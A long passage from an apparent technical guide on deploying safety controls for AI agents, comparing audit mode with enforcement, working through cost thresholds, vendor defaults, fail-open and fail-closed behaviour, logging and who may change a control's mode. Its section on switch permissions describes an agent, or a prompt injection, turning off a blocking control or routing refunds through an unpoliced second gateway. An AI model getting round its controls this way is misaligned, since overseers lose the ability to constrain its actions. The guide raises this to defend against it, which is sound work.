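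Enforcement helps a team find only the errors that block legitimate work, because users complain about those. If attackers change their methods and the control starts to miss attacks, users have nothing to complain about. An antivirus with year-old signatures appears to work equally well whether it is blocking or monitoring, so a team has to test for missed attacks in any mode.

### What a log is still worth

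A control that only logs still does much more than one that is switched off. After the Department of Justice contacted Target, the company's investigators searched its computer logs and found the FireEye alerts of 30 November and 2 December, according to a Bloomberg article that Schneier (2014) quotes in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*. Logs can also help during an attack. The responses at Beaumont and the Department of Health both started from alerts, and both organisations escaped most of the damage. Even a domain owner who does not yet block forged mail can learn from DMARC reports that a phishing campaign is under way and warn customers.

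This only works if the log survives the attack. The HSE collected its antivirus alerts on one central server, and the ransomware encrypted that server beyond recovery, so the HSE could no longer establish which detections had reached its staff before the attack. It did not store logs from its other systems centrally, so it depended on an outside firm to reconstruct events. An AI team should keep the control's verdicts where neither the agent nor an attacker who takes control of it can alter them.

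The reply is a good argument for using audit mode rather than leaving a control off. It is a weaker argument for staying in audit mode, because an enforcing control can also keep a log. Audit mode has one small advantage over enforcement, since an uninterrupted attack leaves a fuller record of what the attacker wanted. That record is worth having if the attack does little harm or takes place in a test environment.

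### How far this carries over to AI

AI agents often act faster than the attackers in these cases. The HSE had 44 days between the first detection and the encryption, and Target had about two days between FireEye's first alert and the first loss of data. An agent can pay out a refund in a second. A team that reads the log afterwards can't stop that payment, though it may stop the next one. A log is more useful against someone who rewords a jailbreak dozens of times, because the team may be able to suspend the account before an attempt succeeds.

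AI classifiers also tend to give weaker evidence of an attack. Cobalt Strike on a hospital's server rarely has an innocent explanation, so blocking it would have done the HSE little harm. A jailbreak classifier may flag several innocent prompts for every real attack. These false alarms make a period in audit mode easier to justify, but they also make people more likely to ignore the alerts, as they did at Neiman Marcus.

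Leaving an AI filter off or only logging may do less harm than these cases suggest, because the model's training may still lead it to refuse a prompt that the filter would have blocked. Training gives less protection against an oversized refund, because the request looks legitimate once the agent has accepted the customer's story.

The email figures probably reveal little about large AI companies, which can assign a team to each new control. They are more relevant to those companies' customers. A small firm that turns on a cloud provider's detect mode, much like the owner of a domain with the policy "none", has few people to read the reports, and nothing breaks if it never revisits the setting. Cloud providers could measure how often this happens, because they can see how long each customer's controls have stayed in audit mode.

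## Choosing between audit first and enforcement from the first day

A new control lets harm through while it is in audit mode, but if it enforces before anyone has tuned it, it blocks legitimate work. Which is worse depends on how often the control is wrong, how often attacks come and how much damage each mistake does. Vendors and government agencies give conflicting advice, partly because they have different controls in mind.

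### The case for auditing first

Wazuh, a security software company, makes Lumen, a tool that checks the traffic between employees' computers and AI services. Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce* tells customers to collect data, tune the rules and then enforce them, on the grounds that "Blocking legitimate work is as costly as missing an attack". A new Lumen installation blocks nothing until an administrator both assigns a policy that does more than log and switches the computer from monitoring to enforcing.

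The best argument for auditing first is that nobody knows in advance how a control will behave on a particular customer's traffic, because a vendor cannot test its rules on every company's jargon and account number formats. An audit also interrupts nobody, so a customer can apply it widely from the start. Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, the manual for a product that checks AI agents' sessions, gives this as a reason the product's policies only audit by default.

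False positives can also interfere with safety work. Elhanafy (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum for help with an agent meant to detect and respond to signs of self-harm. Azure's self-harm filter kept disrupting it. Even at the filter's most lenient setting, the agent sometimes ignored its instructions to call a tool or stopped before finishing. A customer with a problem like this may abandon the control, as some domain owners apparently did with DMARC.

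### The case for enforcing from the start

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants software makers, including makers of AI systems, to ship products that are "secure by default". *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which CISA expanded in October 2023 with the NSA, the FBI and partners from a dozen other countries, defines this as protection against the most common attacks at no extra charge and with no extra steps for the customer. CISA complains that many security controls are "toggled off by default" and that customers have to find and follow a "hardening guide" to turn them on.

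Many customers never apply the hardening guide, because their technical staff are overloaded or do not know it exists. A safe default set by the maker protects all of them at once. CISA compares safe defaults to seat belts, which come with every new car, and wants software to keep warning administrators about unsafe settings, as a car chimes at an unbelted driver. It would replace the hardening guide with a "loosening guide" that explains what customers can relax and the risks of doing so.

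AI classifiers routinely mistake legitimate requests for attacks, while CISA's main examples, such as unique passwords and a second login step for administrators, rarely do. CISA opposes leaving each customer to find a control and turn it on, but it accepts that some practices may need changes for AI and that safer defaults can affect how customers use a product. It also asks makers to test their security features in the field. A maker could follow this advice by auditing a new classifier with a few willing customers and then shipping it in enforcement mode to everyone else.

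Azure's main filters enforce by default. As of mid-2026, Microsoft blocks jailbreak attempts and any prompt or answer that its classifiers grade as medium or high in any of four harm categories. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the four harm filters off or put them in audit mode. In late 2025, Microsoft's *Configure content filters* said that only "managed customers" could apply and that it was not currently possible to become one, so new customers could not put these filters in audit mode. Guardrails for agents, which are still in preview, have no option to report without blocking, even for the optional classifiers.

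The rule is looser for attacks than for harmful content. Any customer can switch off the jailbreak classifier for a model. The classifier for indirect attacks, which are prompt injections hidden in documents, was off by default in late 2025. It works only if the application marks which text comes from documents, which may be why Microsoft did not turn it on for everyone.

Microsoft advises customers to "Start restrictive, then relax", the reverse of Wazuh's order. Confusingly, it also recommends beginning with "higher severity thresholds", although a threshold of "high" blocks only the worst content. A customer who followed that wording literally would start with the most lenient setting.

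### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

The AI company Anthropic went further and enforced a control before it knew whether the model needed one. Its policy requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 met that threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, and the company could not rule out the need for the protections. It released the model in May 2025 with classifiers that blocked dangerous prompts and answers in real time, and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary.

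Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before a model definitely required them, and because it expected to need time to improve them in use. It also limited disruption to legitimate users by keeping the classifiers narrow. At first they covered only biological weapons, and they targeted long, detailed help rather than single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

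Anthropic had already tested the classifiers on an earlier model before the launch, paying outside researchers to look for ways around them. It kept tuning them after enforcement began. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, published later that year, reports that the company had halved the rate of false positives since May.

Anthropic made a similar choice with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. The safeguards sent requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals, a news site. Anthropic defended its very broad biology classifier by saying the alternative was to hold back the model until the safeguards were better. Users would then have had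 the weaker model for every request, instead of only for those that were wrongly flagged, so enforcing early was a smaller loss for users than a comparison with an unfiltered Fable 5 suggests.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, two of them harmful. A control catches 83% of the harmful calls, or 1.66 a day on average, and each legitimate call it blocks costs $2 in lost work. It wrongly blocks 8.5% of legitimate calls before tuning and 0.4% after. The traffic, the number of harmful calls and the $2 are invented. The error rates come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where the 8.5% and 0.4% are for two stages of one system rather than for a control before and after tuning.

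The untuned control makes about 8,500 false blocks a day, which cost $17,000. The tuned one makes about 400, which cost $800. Enforcement pays when the harm it prevents is worth more than the work it blocks:

harmful calls caught per day × cost of one harmful call > false blocks per day × cost of one false block

The two sides are equal when a harmful call costs about $480 ($800 / 1.66) for the tuned control, or about $10,200 ($17,000 / 1.66) for the untuned control. The table shows the company's total daily loss from harmful calls and false blocks at three costs per harmful call.

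| Cost of one harmful call | Audit mode | Enforcing, untuned | Enforcing, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | $17,034 | $834 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $18,700 | $2,500 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | $34,000 | $17,800 |

If a harmful call costs less than about $480, enforcement costs more than it saves, even after tuning, and the company should improve the control further or drop it. Between $480 and $10,200, the company should audit first and enforce once it has tuned the control. Above $10,200, it should enforce at once and tune while enforcing. If a harmful call costs $50,000, each day in audit mode costs $66,000 more than enforcing the untuned control.

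The company can start enforcing before it finishes tuning. If each harmful call costs $5,000, the control prevents $8,300 of harm a day, which is what 4,150 false blocks would cost. Enforcement therefore saves money once the false positive rate falls below about 4.2%, and waiting for the rate to reach 0.4% would waste money.

The results also show that Wazuh's premise, that a false block is as bad as a missed harmful call, is too strong if taken literally. Even the tuned control makes about 240 false blocks for each harmful call it stops, so under that premise nobody should ever enforce it. Wazuh's advice makes more sense as a warning that the harm from false blocks accumulates.

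The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. When Anthropic's control wrongly blocks its coding agent, the agent usually tries another way. If that costs 10 cents instead of $2, the thresholds fall to about $24 and $510, and many more companies should enforce from the first day.

Tuning can also make a control miss more attacks. In Anthropic's tests, the stage with 8.5% false positives missed 6.6% of harmful actions, compared with 17% for the full system, although both figures come from only 52 cases. With those rates, the threshold for enforcing from the first day falls to about $9,100 per harmful call. Above about $78,000, the company should keep the stricter version permanently, because the few extra attacks it stops would cost more than the work it blocks.

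### Adding the risk of an outage

Suppose enforcing immediately has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and auditing first reduces that chance to 1%, counting any outage during the audit. Auditing first then reduces the expected loss by $40,000.

The company pays for an outage once but for false blocks every day, so the outage's effect on the threshold for enforcing at once depends on how long tuning takes. Spread over 20 days, the $40,000 comes to $2,000 a day and raises that threshold from $10,200 to about $11,400. Over 5 days, it comes to $8,000 a day and raises the threshold to about $15,100. The possible outage therefore strengthens the case for auditing first much more when the audit is short. It hardly changes the lower threshold. The remaining 1% chance of an outage has an expected cost of $10,000, or about $27 a day over a year, so enforcing the tuned control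 pays above about $500 instead of $480.

These figures apply only if audit mode can find the cause of an outage without triggering the outage. If the most likely cause is a control that overloads its own servers, as happened at Cloudflare in 2019, audit mode carries the same risk and the threshold stays near $10,200.

A control that fails open, like Wazuh's Lumen, makes some outages much cheaper. In the example, a day without the control lets through an extra 1.66 harmful calls, which at $5,000 each cost $8,300, far less than a $1 million outage. But if one harmful call costs more than about $600,000, a day of unchecked traffic costs more than a day without service, and the control should fail closed. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to try to overload the control, and it doesn't help if the control is working but wrongly blocks everyone.

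### Where the calculation fails

The calculation treats harm as a daily cost that the company can absorb and average out. This makes little sense for a loss that would bankrupt the company or kill people. It also gives no useful answer when the probability is a guess. Suppose a model's help with a weapon could cause $1 trillion of damage. If the control has a one in 10 million chance of preventing this each day, it is worth $100,000 a day, but if the chance is one in a billion, it is worth only $1,000. The untuned control costs $17,000 a day, so it is worth running under the first estimate but not the second, and no test can show which is right.

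In such a case, it is better to risk the mistake that the company can correct. Anthropic could remove its classifiers if Claude Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but nobody could undo an attack. This reasoning supports enforcing early, but it doesn't justify blocking everything that might be dangerous. A biology filter that stops vaccine research may also lead to deaths, and that harm is hard to see in a log. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, which reduces this harm.

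The attack rate is often unknown too, and audit mode may not reveal it. If there are 0.2 harmful calls a day instead of two, both thresholds are ten times as high. Yet only about one in 5,100 of the untuned control's flags is a real attack, so a random sample of 500 flags would contain no attack about nine times out of ten. The same sample would clearly show that the control produces too many false positives. Audit mode therefore measures the disruption from enforcing much better than the benefit, which can bias a team towards more auditing.

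Attackers also adapt to enforcement. In audit mode the control blocks nothing, so the log shows how often it catches people who have no reason to avoid it. Once it blocks them, they try something else. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting past the control, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better. Limiting repeated attempts would reduce the chance.

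Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks after it activated ASL-3. It aimed to use them to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of each discovery, depending on the threat. A team in audit mode cannot learn how attackers respond to blocking, which is another argument for enforcing early. But enforcement also lets attackers start learning about the control.

Finally, as with DMARC, the person who decides may not be the one harmed. If a company counts only its own losses, it will audit for too long. Regulators and cloud providers therefore have a reason to set stricter defaults than companies would choose, much as CISA recommends.

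### Mixed schemes

A team can enforce some controls from the first day and audit the rest. Wazuh offers a ready-made policy that blocks hostile instructions and malicious links, removes passwords and other secrets from prompts, and only logs everything else. Leaving secrets in audit mode would expose them, because a password that an employee pastes into a prompt would reach the AI provider as typed. Wazuh recommends this policy for evaluations and small pilots, but advises customers to study their own traffic before enforcing controls across a whole company.

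In the worked example, suppose the company also has a narrow rule that catches one of the two harmful calls each day and wrongly blocks only 50 legitimate ones. The wrongful blocks cost $100 a day, so enforcing the rule saves money if a harmful call costs more than $100. At $5,000 per harmful call, the company gains $4,900 a day by enforcing the narrow rule immediately. Enforcing the broad, untuned control would lose it $8,700 a day compared with auditing.

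The narrow rule also makes it less urgent to enforce the broad one. If the broad control blocks everything the narrow rule blocks, including its false positives, then adding it stops only 0.66 more harmful calls a day and costs another $16,900. The threshold for enforcing it before tuning therefore rises from $10,200 to about $25,600. A team can start by looking for a few rules with very few false positives and take more time over the rest.

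Live blocking can also work alongside slower checks that only record. Anthropic combines its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that run afterwards. The slower classifiers cannot stop an answer, but they can find jailbreaks that the live ones missed, which the team can use to improve the blocking. They also help measure false positives. Unlike controls in ordinary audit mode, they may never need to move to enforcement.

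The mode can also vary between users. Speakeasy suggests trying a new enforcing policy on a small group, confirming that its findings are real, and then extending it to more users. It also recommends keeping enforcing and auditing policies separate, so that changing one does not affect the other.

Some responses make each false positive cheaper. Speakeasy's product can warn a user and ask for confirmation, or let a blocked user request an exception that an administrator can later revoke. If a false positive costs 20 cents instead of $2, the threshold for enforcing the untuned control falls from $10,200 to about $1,000. Asking for confirmation protects against an agent's mistakes better than against a malicious user, who will confirm the action.

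For some risks, a product can only log what happened. Speakeasy's rules for destructive commands, such as deleting a database table, detect the commands only after they have run, so the rules can flag them but not block them. A customer who wants to prevent such a deletion needs a different control, such as removing the agent's permission to delete tables.

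## Building the control behind a switch

A team must be able to change a new control's mode later without releasing new software, whether it audits the control first or enforces it at once. Adding a setting for this is easy, but it is harder to decide what the setting covers, what happens when the setting is missing or the control breaks, and who may change the setting.

### Separating the decision from the action

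The code that decides whether to allow a request should be separate from the code that enforces the decision. Audit mode and enforcement can then share the same decision code, which makes the audit log good evidence of what enforcement would do. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes this split for ordinary software, where a program sends the details of a request to Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose rule checker, then enforces the decision it gets back. In AgentCore, the policy engine makes the decision and the gateway enforces it. In log-only mode, the engine makes the same decision, but the gateway doesn't enforce it.

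The logic for one control takes only a few lines:

```
settings = read_settings()     # once per request
mode = settings.mode           # OFF, AUDIT or ENFORCE

if mode == OFF:
    return run(call)

verdict = decide(call, settings.rules, settings.time_limit)
record(call, verdict, mode, settings.version)

if mode == ENFORCE:
    if verdict == DENY:
        return refuse(call)
    if verdict == ERROR and settings.on_error == FAIL_CLOSED:
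        return report_unavailable(call)

return run(call)
```

The "decide" step receives the call, the rules and a time limit but not the mode, so its decision cannot depend on the mode. If it crashes or runs out of time, it has to return "ERROR" instead of stopping the program. The "record" step needs similar protection, because a full disk should not stop a refund in audit mode. Each record includes the mode, so that nobody mistakes a denial logged in audit mode for an actual refusal.

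The program reads the settings only once per request because someone may change them while the request is in progress. A related mistake is to check a flag for the user's group in one part of the program and for the user in another. GitLab, which makes a software development platform, warns its developers that this can make a feature both on and off within the same request. A safety control with this fault might audit an agent's prompt and then enforce its rules on the agent's tool call.

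Even with shared code, audit mode checks some answers that enforcement does not. Enforcement stops a blocked prompt before it reaches the model, so there is no answer to check. In audit mode, the model answers the flagged prompt, and the control may flag the answer too. A team that adds flagged prompts to flagged answers will count those exchanges twice and overestimate how many enforcement would block.

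### Named modes

One setting with the values "off", "audit" and "enforce" covers all three modes without contradictory combinations. A single on-off flag can't represent audit mode. Adding a second flag, "enforce", creates four combinations, including a control that is off but enforcing, and different parts of the program may handle that combination differently.

A control's mode (audit or enforcement) and the action it takes after a flag, such as blocking or masking, should be separate settings. AWS combines them in Bedrock Guardrails, where the action "NONE" means audit mode. To audit a rule that masks phone numbers, the customer replaces "ANONYMIZE" with "NONE", and someone has to remember which action to restore when enforcement starts. AgentCore has a separate field for the mode, so a rule can move to enforcement without other changes.

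The component that acts must also be able to carry out the chosen action. Google's data protection service can mask personal details in a prompt, but Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that Model Armor does not pass the masked text to the platform that runs Gemini. In blocking mode, it blocks the whole prompt instead. Speakeasy's option to warn users and ask for confirmation also turns into blocking wherever confirmation is impossible. A customer who expected masking or a warning would underestimate how disruptive each false positive would be.

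The names of settings can also mislead. When an AgentCore customer lists the rules, each one has both an enforcement mode and a status. In AWS's example, a violence filter has the mode "LOG_ONLY" and the status "ACTIVE", but "ACTIVE" is also AgentCore's name for an enforcing rule. Anyone who reads the status instead of the mode will think the filter is blocking.

### One switch or one per rule

A single switch for the whole system is easy to find in an emergency, while a switch for each rule lets a team audit one rule and keep the others enforcing. AgentCore has both, and they combine as follows:

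| | Rule is ACTIVE | Rule is LOG_ONLY |
|---|---|---|
| **Engine is in ENFORCE** | The gateway enforces the rule | AgentCore only logs the rule's result, while other active rules still block |
| **Engine is in LOG_ONLY** | AgentCore only logs the result | AgentCore only logs the result |

A log-only engine overrides every rule marked active. This is easy to miss because the list of rules shows each rule's mode but not the engine's, which is part of the gateway's configuration. A security team could promote a rule, see "ACTIVE" in the list and assume the rule is being enforced while the gateway still lets everything through.

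Rules that grant permission can cause the opposite surprise, where an attempt to relax the control makes it stricter. If a team changes the refund rule described earlier to log-only while the engine is enforcing, the engine stops applying the rule's permission for amounts under $1,000. Unless another active rule permits refunds, the gateway then refuses all of them, including the one for $500. To audit the limit safely, the team can keep an active rule that permits all refunds and add a log-only rule that forbids refunds of $1,000 or more.

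In Model Armor, narrower settings usually override broader ones. A project's baseline settings override the organisation's, and a template attached to a single request overrides the project's. Google Cloud rejects new templates that are less strict than the baseline. However, a project's administrator can disable the inherited baseline, so a central security team cannot assume that its setting applies everywhere.

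AgentCore's order of precedence lets a team stop all blocking with one change, which helps in an outage but is dangerous if someone does it by accident. Model Armor's order suits projects with different needs but weakens central control. A designer can also apply the strictest setting, as Google does when a project's Model Armor baseline and Gemini's own safety filters both apply to a request. Loosening one setting by mistake then has less effect, but in an emergency the team may have to find and change several settings.

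### When the setting is missing

Someone will eventually omit the mode, and in AgentCore the result depends on how the customer sets up the gateway. The user guide lists enforcement as the engine's default, while the API reference lists the mode as a required field. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfig*, which documents an experimental library for setting up AWS services from code, lists log-only as the default.

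Model Armor's default mode similarly depends on how it is set up. In a beta library that Google Cloud documented in October 2025, a template that doesn't set an enforcement type inspects and blocks. But when a customer uses the command line to turn on Model Armor for all of a project's Gemini calls, it starts in inspect-only mode.

AWS explains that a Bedrock guardrail does nothing until a customer attaches it, usually by naming it in each request to the model. An administrator can also impose one on every request in an account or organisation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*.

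Google's *Safety settings* lists "Off" as the default for the adjustable filters in Gemini 2.5 and later models, on the grounds that the models are already safe enough for most uses. Google still blocks some content, such as material that endangers children, whatever the customer chooses. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* confusingly defines an unspecified threshold as "Block using the default threshold", although the default for these models is "OFF", which blocks nothing.

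| Product and setting | Default | Blocks if the customer does nothing more? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore, single rule | ACTIVE | Yes, if the engine enforces |
| AgentCore, policy engine | ENFORCE in the user guide, LOG_ONLY in the experimental library | Depends on the tool |
| Model Armor, template | Inspect and block | Yes, once attached to a request |
| Model Armor, project baseline for Gemini from the command line | Inspect only | No |
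| Speakeasy, policy | Log for review | No |
| Bedrock Guardrails | No guardrail attached | No, unless an administrator imposes one |
| Gemini API, adjustable filters | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | No |
| Azure, main filters | Block medium and high severity | Yes |

A new control should reject a configuration that doesn't specify a mode, as AgentCore's programming interface does, so that the customer has to choose one. If an established control is enforcing and can no longer reach its settings, it should keep using the last valid copy and alert the team, because returning to "off" would remove protection over a configuration fault.

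With GitLab's flags, that loss can happen unnoticed. If a developer's code refers to a flag that nobody has defined, the program raises an error in development and testing but treats the flag as off in production. This is sensible for an unfinished button, but if the flag controlled a safety check, a misspelt name that the tests missed would switch off the protection without any error.

Missing or wrong rules can be as harmful as a missing mode. An AgentCore engine that is enforcing but has no rules refuses every tool call, because it denies by default. AWS also warns that a wrong guardrail identifier in an organisation-wide policy can leave safeguards unenforced and make the models unusable. Blank fields crashed Google Cloud in June 2025, which is another reason to check settings before distributing them.

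### A check that leaves the action to the application

In June 2026, Amazon went further in separating deciding from acting. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks, which checks text for harmful content, attacks on the model or personal information. It returns scores between 0 and 1 and never blocks or masks anything. The application sets the threshold and chooses the action, so the switch between audit mode and enforcement has to be in the application's code.

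This suits agents because the same score can matter more at some steps than at others. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* notes that developers can call the API before a tool runs, after the tool returns a result, or at any other point. An application might refuse a payment if the prompt injection score is above 0.3, but refuse a web search only if it is above 0.8. It could also send cases with scores in between to a person.

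However, every team has to write the enforcement code, and some will not finish it. An application that only calls the service and logs the scores is permanently in audit mode, and Amazon has no mode setting that would show this. Teams also have no guardrail identifier or version to track. That saves work, but the application has to record which checks and thresholds it used, or nobody will be able to work out later why it allowed a payment.

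The application also has to handle incomplete results. AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* can return errors for missing permission, too many requests, internal faults and an unavailable service, none of which includes a score. If a developer's code treats a missing score as zero, the application unintentionally fails open. The results for personal information also include a field that shows whether the list is truncated. An application that masks each listed item should check that field to confirm that the list is complete.

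### Choosing to fail open or fail closed

MuleSoft sells a gateway that can send prompts and answers to Bedrock Guardrails for checking. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* gives each check 5 seconds by default, and customers can set the limit from 1 to 30 seconds. If the check fails or times out, the gateway rejects the request with error 503 (service unavailable). Customers can let unchecked traffic through instead, but this option is off by default.

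The time limit matters as much as the choice of what happens afterwards. Five seconds is 50 times Uber's target for its own checks, and an exchange with two slow checks could take almost 10 seconds longer without triggering an error. A longer limit also lets more requests pile up. If a service receives 100 requests a second and Bedrock stops responding, about 500 requests will be waiting with a 5-second limit, compared with 100 with a 1-second limit. The shorter limit protects the service better but rejects more requests when Bedrock is only slow.

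MuleSoft's gateway returns a different error, 403, when content breaks the rules, so an agent can tell a refusal from an outage worth retrying.

A control that fails closed can block traffic even in audit mode if its mode and failure behaviour are set in different products. The customer sets the guardrail's mode in AWS and the failure behaviour in MuleSoft. A guardrail in detect mode should block nothing, but if Bedrock goes down, MuleSoft would still reject the traffic by default. A customer who wants the trial to block nothing therefore has to turn on MuleSoft's fail-open option and turn it off again when enforcement begins.

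Failing closed also does not block content that the control never examines. MuleSoft's gateway does not check streamed answers, which appear on the user's screen bit by bit as the model writes them. Many chatbots stream their answers, so a customer could turn on answer checks, set failures to block, and still have every answer go out unchecked.

Model Armor's connection to Gemini fails open if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region. In blocking mode it still returns errors for configuration problems, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota. This division is reasonable because an outage usually ends by itself, while a missing permission could leave traffic unchecked for months if no error drew attention to it.

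An application can withhold answers that a fail-open filter let through unchecked. With Azure's filter, a developer can identify these answers by looking for the error note described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Speakeasy lets customers choose whether each policy that uses an AI model as the judge fails open or closed, so a customer can fail closed for payments and open for low-risk tasks, such as looking up the weather.

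### Who may change the switch

Only a few named people should have permission to change a control's mode, and permission to edit the application should not automatically grant it. Speakeasy requires administrator permissions to view or change its policies, and Google Cloud has a special role for managing Model Armor's baseline. In AWS, individual accounts cannot modify a guardrail that the organisation imposes on them.

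A team can require a second person's approval to promote a control, but during an outage there isn't time to wait for approval to demote one. A workable compromise is to let the engineer on call demote a control alone, with a system that automatically notifies the control's owner and returns the control to enforcement after a few hours unless someone extends the change. The owner also has to be notified when someone reduces the share of traffic a control covers without turning it off. GitLab's software publishes an event when someone turns a flag on or off, but not when someone changes the percentage of users it covers. With a similar system, a team might never hear that a control had gone from 100% of traffic to 1%.

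The agent under control must not be able to change the switch. If the control refuses an action, the agent may treat the refusal as an obstacle to its task and try to change the switch, which may take only a single command. A prompt injection could also contain an instruction to change it. AgentCore applies a rule change within seconds, so a person is unlikely to notice the change before it takes effect.

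An agent may get this power by accident. PolicyLayer, which sells a product for restricting agents' tools, points out that AWS's toolkit for AgentCore gives agents a tool for creating gateways. An agent with that tool and broad permissions might create a second gateway without a policy engine and send refunds through it. The same risk arises when an engineer runs an agent under their own administrator account. The agent should have a separate account that cannot change modes, rules, thresholds or failure settings, and the refund system should accept calls only from the approved gateway.

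### Testing every state before release

GitLab requires both states of a flag to work for as long as the flag exists, and recommends automated tests for each. A safety control has more states to test, because its behaviour also depends on the verdict and on whether the check itself works:

| Mode | Rules permit the call | Rules forbid the call | Check crashes or times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Call runs | Call runs, with no verdict | Check does not run |
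| Audit | Call runs | Call runs, log shows a denial | Call runs, log shows an error |
| Enforcement, fail open | Call runs | User or agent gets a refusal | Call runs, log shows an error |
| Enforcement, fail closed | Call runs | User or agent gets a refusal | User or agent gets an "unavailable" error |

The tests should also cover a missing mode, an empty set of rules and a change of mode during a request.

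Tests can miss problems with a new safety control if the control is off by default in the test environment. GitLab turns on all flags by default in its ordinary automated tests, but not in its end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole product as a user would. If a team did the same, its end-to-end tests wouldn't check what users see when the control refuses a request unless someone wrote a test that turned the control on.

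### Removing temporary flags and keeping emergency ones

Every flag adds states to test. Ten independent on-off flags have 1,024 combinations, and most teams will try only a few. GitLab therefore records which group owns each flag and limits how long most flags may last. The limit is two months for flags that reduce the risk of a release, four for those that hide unfinished work and six for those on beta features. Flags for running the service in an emergency have no limit, but their owners have to keep instructions for using them and confirm every 12 months that they still need them.

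A safety control typically needs both temporary and long-lived switches. Once the control is stable, the team should delete the flag that exposed the new code to a growing share of traffic. The mode setting and the emergency off switch should stay, because the team may need to demote the control years later. GitLab advises developers to build long-lived choices as ordinary settings instead of flags, which also lets customers see and change them.

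A deadline on the rollout flag helps keep teams from forgetting a control in audit mode, because someone has to decide whether to promote the control, extend the trial or delete the code. That decision should not be automated. GitLab has a tool that removes old flags by applying a change the developer prepared in advance, which assumes the feature is already on. For a control still in audit mode, such a change could start enforcement before anyone had read the logs.

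Deleting a flag can also switch a control off. GitLab warns that separate programs, such as code editor extensions, may still check a flag after developers have removed it. If such a program treats the missing flag as "off", it will stop running the control just when the main product has made it permanent. GitLab tells developers to make these programs treat the feature as on once its rollout is final. It calls this "fail-open", although for a safety control it means the protection stays on.

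## Running the control in audit mode and reading the results

If the log is complete and the team labels a carefully chosen sample, an audit can show, within a known margin of error, how much legitimate work a control would block. It provides much less information about how much harm the control would stop.

### What to log and how to protect it

Each log entry should contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct the verdict later: the request and session IDs, the customer and task, the rule and classifier versions, the score, the threshold, and whether the check finished. The team needs the score because it may later want a different threshold, and the session ID because one block can ruin a whole task.

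Logs can lose entries without any error. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes the gateway that carries PayPal's requests to AI models, where new controls start in audit mode. The gateway first sent its usage records through a queue in memory, and records were lost when the queue filled up, retries ran out, a server shut down, or a user disconnected before the answer finished. Losses like these would bias an audit, because controls are most likely to work poorly under heavy load and users are most likely to give up on slow requests. PayPal moved the records to the access log of its proxy, the program that all the traffic passes through. The proxy logs even interrupted requests. PayPal ran the old and new systems side by side to compare them. A simpler way to check for missing entries is to compare the number of verdicts each day with the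 number of requests.

Logs can also contain false entries. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small system in which language models write daily digests and analyses. Wu built an observer to flag output that reads well but is false, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" that a model had made up from error pages. For about two months, the observer's own automated tests added fake failures to the production log roughly three times a day. Wu noticed only when pulling the data to decide whether to promote the observer. Test traffic needs a separate log, or at least a label that the tests cannot omit.

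Reviewers need the text of flagged requests to judge them, but that text may contain passwords, medical details or instructions for an attack. The team should store it apart from the verdicts, let only a few reviewers read it, and delete it after a fixed period. PayPal keeps callers' identities out of most of its general metrics and holds them in a restricted store. It also generates its own request IDs, so a caller cannot reuse an ID to make one request look like a duplicate of another. Every policy change adds a permanent record, which would let a team tell whether a sudden rise in flags came from new traffic or an edited rule.

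### How long to watch

AWS recommends "days or weeks" of real traffic. The right length for the audit depends on which errors the team is looking for. An error that affects a common kind of request shows up almost immediately. On its first production run, Wu's observer flagged the star ratings in about ten sources as repetitive filler, and it would have done so every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the observer then flagged nothing for the 26 days of the formal audit.

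Rare errors take longer to appear, and some occur only on certain dates. For example, an audit from the 3rd to the 17th of the month will miss an invoicing job that runs on the 30th. The audit should cover at least one full cycle of scheduled work and a minimum number of requests for each tool and each large customer. If the team changes the rules, the threshold or the classifier, the count starts again.

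The people who decide when to end audit mode often built the control, and they may be tempted to stop after a good week. Wu wrote down the conditions for promotion before reading the audit data. There had to be no unfixed, recurring false positive, almost no model cost on days without flags, and either one confirmed catch by the observer or a period with no flags. The last condition let Wu promote a detector that had never caught anything in production. This is defensible for a tool that only alerts a person and is easy to switch back, but it would be a weak reason to enforce a classifier that delays every request.

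Wu's observer also raised no flags during its first 12 recorded days of enforcement. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and Wu reported it as undefined because there were no flags. A team with an empty log should do the same rather than report no false positives and call the control 100% precise.

### Reading AgentCore's metrics

AgentCore's rules have been able to use the classifiers from Bedrock Guardrails since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). For rules in audit mode, AWS publishes these main metrics:

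| Metric | What it records | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceScore | The classifier's score | Choosing a threshold |
| LogOnlyMatches | Requests on which the audited rule fired | Finding the flag rate |
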